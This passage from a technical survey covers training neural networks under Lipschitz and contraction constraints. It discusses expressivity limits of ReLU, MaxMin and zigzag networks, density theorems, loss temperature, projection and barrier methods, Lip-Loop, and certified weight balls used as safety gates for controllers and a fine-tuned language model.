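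Excluding some weights doesn't always exclude the function they compute. Capping $|a|$ and $|b|$ at 1 rules out $a=2$, $b=0.45$, although $|ab|=0.9$. No single neuron under the cap computes $2\tanh(0.45x)$, because such a neuron's output never exceeds 1. Four neurons together can compute it, each with input weight 0.45 and output weight 0.5. The two layer norms are then 0.9 and 1, so the certificate requires three extra neurons but doesn't exclude the function.

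### What layer norms do to ReLU networks

With ReLU, extra neurons don't help in the same way. Consider $f(x)=\sum_iw_i\,\mathrm{relu}(u_ix+b_i)$ with both layer norms at most 1. Neuron $i$ changes the slope of $f$ by $|w_iu_i|$ at its kink, and these changes add up to at most $\|w\|\,\|u\|\le1$. The slope of $|x|$ changes by 2, from −1 to 1, so the steepest multiple such a network can compute is $|x|/2$, however many neurons it has. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves the same limit for other norms. LipSDP, by contrast, certifies the full $|x|$ with two neurons.

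Adding layers doesn't remove the problem. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) considers networks with one output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and any activation that acts on one neuron at a time, never decreases and has slope at most 1. It proves that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. Backpropagation passes the gradient through each layer in turn, and no layer can lengthen it, so every layer has to preserve its length. A ReLU layer does so only where every neuron that receives a nonzero gradient is on, and the layer is linear on those neurons.

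If the limit applies instead to the largest absolute row sum of each matrix, ReLU networks cannot even approximate $|x|$, as Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. Neumayer and colleagues use another result from that work: along any straight line through the input space whose direction has largest coordinate 1, the sizes of such a network's slope changes add up to at most 2, whatever its depth. The slope changes of a zigzag with slopes 1, −1 and 1 add up to 4, so these networks cannot represent it along such a line.

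The effect also appears in trained classifiers. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz limit of 10, and the steepest slope they observed on the training data was closer to 8. In the worst case, about 10% of the neurons were active for every training image, so they added no nonlinearity.

MaxMin avoids this loss because it only reorders its inputs. With $W_0=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,-1)^\top$, the two neurons receive $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, and MaxMin outputs $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$. The output layer $W_1=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$ maps these to exactly $|x|$. Both layers have norm 1, so the network can compute $|x|$ under the same certificate that limited ReLU to $|x|/2$.

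### Which constrained networks can approximate every permitted function

A family of networks is dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions if, for every such function and every error $\varepsilon>0$, some network in the family stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function on a bounded set of inputs. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) proves that 1-Lipschitz networks with one hidden layer and one output are dense in this sense. The activation can be ReLU or any continuously differentiable function that isn't a polynomial. The proof makes the target function slightly less steep, smooths it, and then approximates both its values and its derivatives, which keeps the network's slope below the limit.

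Eckstein limits the slope of the whole function, not of each layer, so the ReLU losses above come from the layer-by-layer certificate. A gate with a complete certifier would avoid them, but that certifier must solve an NP-hard problem.

Anil and colleagues proved density for single-output networks with the GroupSort activation, which sorts the values within each group of neurons. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Their theorem requires every weight matrix after the first to have absolute row sums of at most 1, and the first matrix has a similar limit that depends on the input norm.

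The proof needs two facts. First, a linear function can match any two values that the Lipschitz constraint permits at any two inputs. Second, the maximum and minimum of two networks in the family also belong to the family, because a single network can run both side by side and sort their outputs. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then shows that the family can approximate any function the constraint permits as closely as desired. With spectral norms, the argument for the second fact fails, because stacking two first-layer matrices of norm 1 can give a matrix of norm $\sqrt2$. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although orthogonal matrices worked best in their experiments.

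Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a function that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent on the whole line. It is the zigzag

$$\mathcal N(x)=\begin{cases}x+1&x\le-\tfrac12\\-x&-\tfrac12\le x\le\tfrac12\\x-1&x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

We can see why by writing MaxMin as a rotation, then an absolute value on one coordinate, then another rotation. The first absolute value that has any effect acts on some $\theta x+b$ with $\theta\ne0$. It gives the same result at the two points a distance $\delta/2$ on either side of its kink, so the outputs at those points can differ by at most $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}\,\delta$. But for large $\delta$, the zigzag rises by $\delta-2$ between them, which eventually exceeds this bound as $\delta$ grows.

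This argument holds only if inputs are unbounded. Between −3 and 3, the zigzag rises by only 4 over a distance of 6, so there is no contradiction. Prach and Lampert tested this interval and found that a three-layer MaxMin network of width 40 still visibly deviated from the zigzag after 1,000 epochs.

They solve this by using the zigzag as the activation and training the positions of its two kinks. A network of width 2 with one input and one output can then represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function. A function with $k$ kinks needs $k+5$ linear layers. Neumayer and colleagues had already proved that networks whose trainable activations have three linear pieces can approximate any function that networks with other 1-Lipschitz single-neuron activations can. It remained open whether they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of several inputs.

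Residual layers offer another route. The convex potential layer with a single neuron and $W=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(-1,1)$ computes

$$\begin{bmatrix}x_1+\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)\\x_2-\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\max(x_1,x_2)\\\min(x_1,x_2)\end{bmatrix},$$

so it can sort even though its activation is ReLU. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use this to prove density for networks with one output. Their first theorem puts no separate limit on the linear map that feeds the first residual layer, so an engineer can't enforce it by construction. The second theorem adds constrained linear maps between the residual layers. These networks keep a copy of the input and compute one linear piece at a time, so $d+3$ neurons per layer are enough for $d$ inputs. In practice, engineers usually limit the first map to norm 1 and leave out the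 extra maps, and neither theorem covers that design.

| Network | What the limit applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer | whole function | dense (Eckstein) |
| ReLU | row sums of each layer | cannot approximate $\lvert x\rvert$ (Huster and colleagues) |
| ReLU or tanh | spectral norm of each layer | cannot represent $\lvert x\rvert$ (Anil and colleagues) |
| GroupSort | row sums of each layer after the first | dense (Anil and colleagues) |
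| MaxMin | spectral norm of each layer | cannot represent the zigzag on the whole line (Prach and Lampert) |
| Zigzag activation, one input | spectral norm of each layer | represents every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function (Prach and Lampert) |
| ReLU residual, width $d+3$ | separate limits on every map | dense (Murari and colleagues) |

### Why density promises little about size or training

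A density theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, possibly an enormous one. Eckstein's proof, for example, gives no formula for the width.

A counting argument shows how large the networks may need to be. Suppose the unit cube in $d$ dimensions is divided into $10^d$ small cubes of side 0.1, each containing a cone of slope 1 and height 0.05 that points either up or down. Every choice of directions gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and any two differ by 0.1 somewhere, so a network that approximates one to within less than 0.05 can't do the same for another. The weights therefore have to encode all $10^d$ directions. With 10 inputs, that is 10 billion bits, or about 310 million weights of 32 bits each. The argument applies to unconstrained networks too, so density alone doesn't make a difficult function practical to learn.

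Anil and colleagues measured the effect of depth using high-dimensional functions shaped like circular cones. The score below is the networks' estimate of a Wasserstein distance whose true value is 1. FullSort sorts the whole layer. MaxMin can represent the same functions as FullSort but may need more layers.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
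| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also estimated the distance between MNIST digits and the output of a generator, using MaxMin networks. A higher estimate is better, because a 1-Lipschitz critic can only underestimate the distance on the samples. Spectral normalisation gave 1.36 and orthogonal weights gave 2.16. Spectral normalisation can produce every orthogonal matrix, since it leaves a matrix of norm 1 unchanged, so the optimiser must have failed to find better weights that were available to it.

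Prach and Lampert found similar results with image classifiers. Replacing MaxMin with the more expressive zigzag changed certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 36/255 by less than one percentage point in all nine combinations of dataset and layer type. The starting values of the zigzag's two kinks had a much larger effect. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60.7% when the activations started out equivalent to MaxMin and 51.2% when they started as the identity, although the network could represent the same functions in both runs.

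### Regression

In regression, the constraint itself can force an error, and its minimum size is easy to calculate. If two training inputs are a distance $d$ apart and their targets differ by $\Delta$, every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is wrong by at least

$$\frac{\Delta-Ld}{2}$$

at one of them. For example, a network with limit 1 that has to learn $2x$ between −1 and 1 must be wrong by at least 1 at one end.

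Neumayer and colleagues prove a converse for a single output, that some piecewise linear function passes through all the training points with a Lipschitz constant equal to the largest ratio $\Delta/d$ in the data. An engineer can compute this ratio before training. If it is below the limit, the constraint itself forces no training error, and any error that remains comes from the certificate, the parameterisation, the network's size or the optimiser. A ratio above the limit may reflect only noise, because two nearly identical inputs with slightly different measurements can make it very large.

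In the F-16 results in the previous section, tighter limits raised the test error, but those results don't show how much of the error comes from the limit itself and how much from the certificate.

### Classification and the choice of loss

A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, so the slope of the scores matters less. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz limit therefore need not reduce accuracy in principle. Any ordinary network $g$ has some Lipschitz constant $L$, and dividing its scores by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions. More generally, for two classes separated by any boundary, the signed distance to the boundary is 1-Lipschitz and has the correct sign everywhere.

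The argument also holds for the layer-by-layer certificate. In a ReLU network, dividing each weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases to match divides the output by the product of the norms. The decision boundary stays where it was, but the network loses margin. To separate $|x|>1$ from $|x|<1$, a MaxMin network can compute $|x|-1$, which at $x=1.5$ certifies the full distance of 0.5 to the boundary. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and layer norms of at most 1 can compute $(|x|-1)/2$, which classifies every point identically but certifies only 0.25 at $x=1.5$.

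Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss function. For a score $f(x)$ and a label $y=\pm1$, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-\tau yf(x)})$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, which most software sets to 1. Once an unconstrained network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always reduces this loss further, so its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. For the same reason, if each update is checked instead, training will keep pushing the Lipschitz constant against the limit. A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale up its scores, so $\tau$ determines which examples the loss weights most.

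A small example shows how much this matters. Half of the training examples are negative and lie at $x=0$. Of the others, 45% of the total lie at $x=1$ and 5% at $x=-0.1$. The best 1-Lipschitz function rises with slope 1 on both sides of zero, and only its height remains to be chosen. Minimising the cross-entropy gives:

| Temperature | $f(1)$ | $f(0)$ | $f(-0.1)$ | Accuracy | Certified at radius 0.14 |
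|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.35 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 100% | 45% |

At temperature 1, training produces a function that misclassifies the small group so that the others have a wide margin. At temperature 100, under the same Lipschitz limit, it produces a function that classifies every example correctly, but most of the examples lie too close to the boundary to certify.

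Béthune and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches zero, the minimiser becomes the critic of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network. This critic has the highest average certified margin when misclassified examples are given negative margins, but its error is close to 50% for some data. As $\tau$ grows, training accuracy approaches its maximum and the risk of overfitting increases.

### How the argument compares with measured accuracy

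Two of their experiments support the claim that 1-Lipschitz networks can have complicated decision boundaries. One network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels, so it had enough capacity to memorise the data. With a suitable loss, a small convolutional network with about 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert's much larger networks classified only 73% to 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They trained with a loss that requires a margin and chose the learning rate for certified accuracy, so a good part of the difference probably comes from the training objective, though the architectures also differed.

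But the loss function doesn't explain the whole accuracy gap. Ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, about 7 points above the small network of Béthune and colleagues. On ImageNet they have exceeded 80%, whereas the largest LipNeXt model in the earlier tables reaches 57.0%. That model was trained for certified accuracy, so part of the gap comes from training for robustness. Béthune and colleagues didn't test their argument on ImageNet, and a large 1-Lipschitz network trained there for accuracy alone would be a much better test.

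Certified accuracy can also require a more complicated function than plain accuracy. Suppose a point is labeled positive when both of its coordinates are positive. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is 1-Lipschitz, has two linear pieces and classifies every point correctly. At $(-1,-1)$ it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest positive region is 1.41 away. Certifying the full distance wherever both coordinates are negative requires a function whose graph there is part of a circular cone, which a piecewise linear network can only approximate with many pieces. Prach and Lampert cite a general result of this kind, where the data allow a simple robust classifier but every 1-Lipschitz score function that certifies its robustness needs many more kinks.

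### What a contracting model has to forget

Rescaling the output can't rescue a recurrent model from a contraction constraint, because contraction limits the state itself, whatever the certificate or parameterisation.

A contracting model cannot have two stable states under the same input. Suppose a model must remember whether a switch was last turned on or off. A short pulse sets the state, and the input is zero afterwards. The earlier non-contracting example, $x_{t+1}=2\tanh(x_t)+u_t$, can do this because with zero input it stays near one of its two stable states indefinitely. In a contracting model, the states left by the "on" and "off" pulses converge, and eventually no readout of fixed precision can tell them apart.

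A contracting model also cannot keep oscillating under constant input. A copy of the model running one step ahead would receive the same input, so the gap between the model's state and the copy's would shrink to zero, and the model would settle at a fixed point.

Memory that only has to last for a limited time is possible but can be expensive. With a contraction factor of 0.99 in ordinary distance, a difference in the state shrinks after 500 steps to at most

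$$0.99^{500}\approx0.007$$

of its original size. The gradient with respect to the earlier state shrinks by the same factor, so training gets very little information about what the model should have remembered. To keep half of the difference for 500 steps, the factor has to be at least 0.9986. An output layer can magnify what remains, but it magnifies noise in the state too, and a Lipschitz limit on the output restricts this.

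A weighted norm can get around this. Take a chain of 501 states in which each step moves every value one place along and drops the last. A number that enters the chain is unchanged 500 steps later. The chain still contracts with factor 0.99 in a norm that gives each state 0.99 times the weight of the one before it. The constant for converting back to ordinary distance is $0.99^{-500}$, about 152, which exactly offsets the shrinkage over 500 steps. So $\rho$ alone doesn't determine how long a contracting model can retain information. But this chain needs an extra state for each extra step of memory, and it eventually loses every input.

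### Stable recurrent models in practice

The chain does the same job as a feedforward network that sees the last 501 inputs. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) proves more generally that feedforward networks can approximate stable (that is, contracting) recurrent models well, both when making predictions and when training by gradient descent.

A feedforward network can approximate the model's predictions by computing only the last $k$ steps, one per layer. If the model restarts from a zero state $k$ steps ago and receives the same inputs since then, its current state is wrong by at most $\rho^kR$, where $R$ bounds the length of the true state at the restart. With $R=1$, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 44 steps for $\rho=0.9$ and 459 for $\rho=0.99$.

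So if no feedforward network can do a task, no stable recurrent network can either. Miller and Hardt point out that it is easy to contrive recurrent models that do what no feedforward network can, but they question whether gradient descent could train them.

They also tested stability on several sequence tasks and found that they could often make a recurrent model stable without losing performance. This suggests that many models that seem to need unlimited memory don't use it on ordinary benchmarks. A stable model may still perform worse on a task that requires storing a bit indefinitely.

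Later results on physical systems agree. On the F-16 and robot data, the contracting models beat an LSTM and an ordinary GRU. However, neither task tests long-term memory. Forgetting suits both, because vibrations die out and an estimate of position should stop depending on its initial error.

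## Correcting an update instead of refusing it

A rejection gate throws away a whole update even if only a small part of it breaks the limit. Constraining the architecture avoids this but needs a map for every type of layer. Several other methods keep the ordinary weights and change the update, the loss or the acceptance test.

### Projection after each step

Projection replaces weights that violate the constraint with the nearest weights that satisfy it. In the example where the gate stalled, the limit is $|ab|\le1$, the loss is $(a-3)^2+(b-0.5)^2$, and the weights start at $(1,1)$. A gradient step of size 0.1 proposes $(1.4,\,0.9)$, which violates the limit because the product is 1.26. The nearest permitted point is $(1.32,\,0.76)$, where the loss is 2.89, down from 4.25. Projection removes the outward part of the step and keeps most of the movement along the boundary. Repeating the step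 and the projection leads to the best permitted point, near $(2.98,\,0.34)$.

Under a LipSDP constraint, projecting an update onto the nearest permitted weights requires solving a semidefinite program. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues trained increasingly large versions of their small classifier and found that the barrier method scaled about as well as ordinary training, while projection scaled orders of magnitude worse.

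Gouk and colleagues avoid the semidefinite program by capping each layer's norm at $\lambda$. After every optimiser step, they replace each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\pi(W)=\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|/\lambda)}.$$

A network with $d$ such layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda^d$. To limit a three-layer network's constant to 20, the cap $\lambda$ is set to 2.71. The formula resembles spectral normalisation, but it leaves a matrix unchanged if its norm is below the cap. It also acts on the stored weights after the step, so the gradient doesn't pass through it.

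Scaling the whole matrix can shrink some directions more than necessary. With $\lambda=1$, the formula turns $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ is equally near in spectral norm and leaves the second direction unchanged, but finding such a matrix generally takes a singular value decomposition.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the program computes the norms. Norms computed from row sums or column sums are exact, but power iteration underestimates the spectral norm, so the projected matrix can still exceed the cap. If the estimate is 2% too low in each of 19 layers, the network's Lipschitz bound is 47% higher than intended.

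Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a trained scale, which affects the network's Lipschitz bound, so Gouk and colleagues project those scales as well. A residual block has a bound of 1 plus the product of its inner layers' norms. If that product is 1 in each of ten blocks, the bound for all ten together is 2^10, or 1,024.

Gouk and colleagues used projection mainly to reduce overfitting. The table shows test accuracy for VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 weight layers, when they cap the spectral norms.

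| Data set | Neither | Projection | Batch normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 57.5% | 64.2% | 70.2% |

These accuracies are far above the 1-Lipschitz classifiers' accuracies in earlier tables, but the networks have no comparable guarantee. Gouk and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on held-out images, and even a cap of 2 on each of 19 layers only bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by $2^{19} = 524{,}288$.

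With a tight cap, the method can fail on easy functions. Gouk and colleagues fitted a sine wave with a small, fast ripple on top. With $\lambda=1$ the networks missed even the sine wave, although its slope never exceeds 1, and Gouk and colleagues suspect that the optimiser caused this. For ReLU networks with capped row sums, the certificate is enough to explain the failure, because it excludes the sine wave and projection therefore cannot reach it. The slope changes of such a network add up to at most 2, as the previous section explained, whereas those of a sine wave between −5 and 5 add up to about 6.6.

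### Barriers

A barrier acts before the step, by changing the gradient. If a certificate requires a matrix $M$ to be positive definite, the program minimises the loss minus $\rho\log\det M$, where $\rho>0$ sets the barrier's strength. For the two-weight network, one can use

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&ab\\ab&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \det M=1-(ab)^2.$$

Suppose training has reached $(1.2,\,0.8)$, where the product is 0.96. The table shows the direction of the next step on the same loss.

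| $\rho$ | Direction in $(a,b)$ | Initial rate of change of $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(3.60,\,-0.60)$ | +2.16 |
| 0.01 | $(3.40,\,-0.89)$ | +1.65 |
| 0.1 | $(1.64,\,-3.54)$ | −2.93 |

The strong barrier turns the step inward, and the weak one does so only closer to the boundary. A weak barrier permits a better final point. The combined loss reaches its minimum at a product of 0.92 for $\rho=0.01$ and 0.99 for $\rho=0.001$, so an engineer can start with a large $\rho$ and lower it during training.

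A barrier doesn't prevent a finite step from crossing the boundary. With $\rho=0.01$ and step size 0.1, the weights land on $(1.54,\,0.71)$, whose product is 1.09, and the logarithm is undefined there. Its gradient formula still returns a number, but with the wrong sign, so the barrier term pushes the weights further out. The program therefore has to check every step, including the last, for example with the Cholesky factorisation described earlier, and shorten any step that fails.

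Computing the barrier's gradient requires entries of $M^{-1}$, which is usually a full matrix even when most blocks of $M$ are zero. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues compute only the blocks of the inverse in the same positions as the non-zero blocks of $M$, since the others don't affect the gradient. Training the multipliers along with the weights makes the LipSDP condition nonlinear in the unknowns, because its matrix contains the products $\Lambda_iW_{i-1}$.

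### Lip-Loop

A change of variables removes those products. Lip-Loop, which ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, introduced, first splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with slopes between −1 and 1. For ReLU the split is $\mathrm{relu}(v)=\tfrac12v+\tfrac12|v|$. A network with one hidden layer becomes

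$$f(x)=\tfrac12W_1v+\tfrac12W_1|v|+b_1,\qquad v=W_0x+b_0.$$

Let $\Lambda$ again contain the multipliers. With $Q=\Lambda^{-1}$, $K_1=W_0$, $K_3=\tfrac12W_1W_0$ and $K_4=\tfrac12W_1Q$, the Lipschitz condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2I&0&K_1^\top&K_3^\top\\0&Q&0&K_4^\top\\K_1&0&Q&0\\K_3&K_4&0&I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

This is linear in $L^2$, $Q$ and all the $K$ matrices at once. For the two-neuron network that computes $|x|$, the linear parts cancel, so $K_3=0$. Choosing $Q=2I$ then proves the exact bound of 1.

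The difficulty has moved elsewhere, however. The $K$ matrices must come from an actual network, and the equations that ensure this multiply unknowns, as in $K_3=\tfrac12W_1W_0$. The training problem as a whole is still not convex. Lip-Loop handles it with ADMM, which repeats three operations:

1. Take gradient steps on the weights, with a penalty on their mismatch with the current $K$ and $Q$.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for $L$, $Q$ and $K$, keeping the weights fixed.
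3. Increase the pressure on any mismatch that remains, and stop once it falls below a tolerance.

Ul Abdeen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure isn't guaranteed to converge to the best solution. They add that any converged solution has the robustness guarantee, but the semidefinite program certifies $K$, and the network's weights match $K$ only up to the tolerance, so the final weights need their own certificate. The procedure can also use narrower slope ranges calculated from limits on the input, but the bound then applies only to inputs within those limits.

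The semidefinite program takes time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. On small problems, the method reached lower bounds than the barrier at similar accuracy:

| Method | 2D bound | 2D accuracy | MNIST bound | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 339.1 | 96.0% | 140.6 | 96.5% |
| Barrier | 42.8 | 90.4% | 16.9 | 97.2% |
| Lip-Loop | 35.2 | 91.2% | 9.8 | 97.1% |

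For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose RS-LMI, which penalises each layer's norm using a few fixed random vectors. This is much faster, and they state that the bound holds with high probability. But a layer can stretch a direction perpendicular to all the vectors without penalty, and training can produce such layers because the vectors never change. An engineer who wants a proof should compute the layer norms separately after training. The bound reported on ImageNet, 65,464 at 63% accuracy, is too loose to certify perturbations of a useful size, even if it is valid.

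### Training towards a tight product bound

Instead of using a stronger certifier, an engineer can train the network so that the cheap one works well. Kuang and colleagues add $\mu\hat K$ to the loss, where $\hat K$ is the product of the layer norms. A fixed $\mu$ would not produce a chosen limit $L$, so they adjust it at intervals:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu\,\frac{\hat K}{L}.$$

If the limit is 20, $\mu$ rises by half when the current bound is 30 and halves when the bound is 10. It stops changing only when the bound equals the limit.

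Such a penalty can lower the bound without changing the function. For example, the layers $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,1)$ together compute the identity, but their product bound is 2. Replacing both with the identity matrix lowers the bound to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. In the earlier theorem on linear networks, the bound is exact if and only if every layer stretches all directions equally.

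With nonlinear activations, biases can still make the bound loose, as in the earlier example of neurons that cancel. Kuang and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a pair of outputs, $\cos v$ and $\sin v$. The slopes of the pair are $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, whose squares always add up to 1, so the pair preserves the length of every small change. It also makes biases unnecessary because

$$\sin(v+b)=\sin b\,\cos v+\cos b\,\sin v.$$

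Two waves that cancel now have output weights of zero, so the layer norm reflects the cancellation. The output $3\cos v+4\sin v$ has a maximum slope of exactly 5, the length of its weight vector $(3,4)$. Each pair also has a trainable scale that changes the function without affecting the bound.

They trained MNIST classifiers with layers 100 neurons wide at ten limits. The table gives the training loss at four of them.

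| Limit | Sandwich | Convex potential layer | ReLU with penalty | Cosine–sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 46.4 | $8.0\times10^{-7}$ | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

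The penalty alone works well for ReLU networks at loose limits but poorly at tight ones. At a limit of 10, the penalized ReLU network's training loss is more than seven times that of the sandwich network, so most of the advantage at tight limits comes from the new activation. All the methods reached between 98.05% and 98.79% test accuracy, so the differences in training loss barely affected classification accuracy.

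The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. With a Lipschitz limit of 1 and 32 numbers to store each image, the cosine–sine network had a training error 23% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. No other constrained network did noticeably better than the linear method. These results come from MNIST and a single random seed. The lower loss at the same limit is also only indirect evidence of a tighter product bound, because the results don't measure how close the bound came to the true Lipschitz constant.

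During training the bound moves back and forth across the limit, so the only way to know whether a checkpoint meets the limit is to compute its bound. One of the final classifiers had a bound of 77.60, above the limit of 77.43. Multiplying its last-layer weights and output bias by 0.9977 would bring the bound below the limit without changing any predicted class.

### Certifying a region of weights

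A certified ball, like the earlier box of certified weights, reduces the number of proofs needed. While the weights stay inside the ball, a program only needs to measure their distance from its centre.

The radius follows from the same argument as the certified radius for inputs. Suppose a quantity must stay positive, has the value $m$ at the weights $\theta_0$, and changes by at most $L_\theta$ times the distance the weights move. It then stays positive for all weights closer to $\theta_0$ than

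$$r=\frac{m}{L_\theta}.$$

The constant $L_\theta$ describes how behaviour changes with the weights, and has nothing to do with how fast the output changes with the input.

For LipSDP, the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix can serve as the margin. In the Cholesky example for $|x|$, with limit 1.1 and both multipliers at 1.1, that eigenvalue is 0.064. A change of total length $s$ to the four weights changes any eigenvalue by at most $1.1s$, so every network within 0.058 of the original satisfies the limit. The earlier update from $(1,\,1)$ to $(1.05,\,1.05)$ has length 0.071, which exceeds this distance, and it failed the Cholesky check.

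If the program clips every optimiser step to a length of 0.001, it can take 57 steps from the centre of this ball without a membership test. A tighter analysis of which weights training can reach may allow more steps. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes a set that contains every weight setting a training run could produce if one of its training examples were replaced, and uses it to bound the gap between training and test performance. If a similar set lay entirely inside a certified Lipschitz region, the run would need no membership tests.

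### Balls around a safe controller

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the most extensive experiments with such balls. The main task is to steer a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. The margin $m$ measures how far the robot's paths stay from the obstacles, and $L_\theta$ bounds how far a path moves when the controller's weights change. The guarantee covers a fixed list of start and target positions and is not a Lipschitz bound from input to output.

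Scrivens calculated $L_\theta$ in two ways, by testing sampled changes to the weights and by an analytical method presented as a proof:

| Weights | Margin | Sampled $L_\theta$ | Radius | Analytical $L_\theta$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 0.063 | 53.6 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.2 | 0.026 | 141 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 0.035 | 1,849 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 0.024 | 6,533 | 0.00003 |

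The smallest radius allows almost no training. If the change is spread evenly over 17,408 weights, each can move by only about 0.0000002, roughly twice the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1. Adam's first step at a learning rate of 0.001 would be about 4,000 times too long.

The sampled radii are more useful, but sampling can't prove that they hold. In 240 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only 0.06 along the most sensitive direction, so random tests can easily miss it. The analytical method may not give a proof either, because the preprint describes it as following the sensitivity along the current controller's path, and a proof for the whole ball must also bound how that sensitivity changes inside the ball.

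The membership test takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for simulating the controller. In one run it accepted all 500 proposed changes, but Scrivens had made the changes small enough to fit inside the ball. At the original size, about 19% of changes were safe, and the test accepted none of them.

For comparison, Scrivens trained classifiers to predict which changes were safe. One fixed classifier accepted 37% of the unsafe changes. Another that was retrained along the way accepted only 2% of the unsafe changes, but also only 1% of the safe ones.

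Following the gradient inside a single ball of radius about 0.040 improved the controller's score by 2.95%. That radius is about 19 times the analytical radius for a controller of the same size. With the analytical constant, a ball that large would need a margin of about 5.7, but every margin in the table is below 0.5. The gain therefore appears to depend on using a sampled constant. If improvement is roughly proportional to distance, the analytical radius would allow an improvement of about 0.15%.

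Scrivens chains balls together to go further. When training has used up one ball, the program simulates the new controller, measures its margin, estimates a new $L_\theta$ and draws another ball around the controller. Training through ten balls raised the robot's score by 10.4%, while the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the ball's radius from 0.050 to 0.007. The method therefore slows down as it approaches the boundary, much like a stalled gate.

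On a simulated robot arm, the margin grew instead, from 2.88 to 5.61. In that task, "safe" meant keeping the reward above a threshold, so improving the reward also improved safety. After Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank to 0.001, and one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. A valid radius would have excluded all 6, so multiplying the sampled constants by 2.5, as the program did, was not enough.

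Restricting which weights may change gives larger balls. When only the 240-weight controller's time constants could change, the radius was 37 times larger than when all its weights could change. This could help with fine-tuning, where engineers often freeze most of a model. However, this radius also appears to come from sampled constants.

Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training 1.26 million added weights. Of 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 needed a safety test with 10 adversarial prompts, and all 42 passed. The preprint states that the constants were estimates. The margin appears to be the share of prompts that the model handles safely, which can jump when a single answer changes, so a finite $L_\theta$ may not exist.

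In a second run with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 models it examined. The final model passed only 98% of the prompts, so it counted as unsafe. A gate that started from a passing model, used valid radii and rolled back every rejected step could not have ended with an unsafe model.

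## Checking that the guarantee holds in the trained network

Checking every update and constraining the architecture both produce a set of weights and a claimed bound. The bound can fail to hold even when the mathematics is correct, because a program may compute a norm incorrectly or the deployed network may differ from the certified one.

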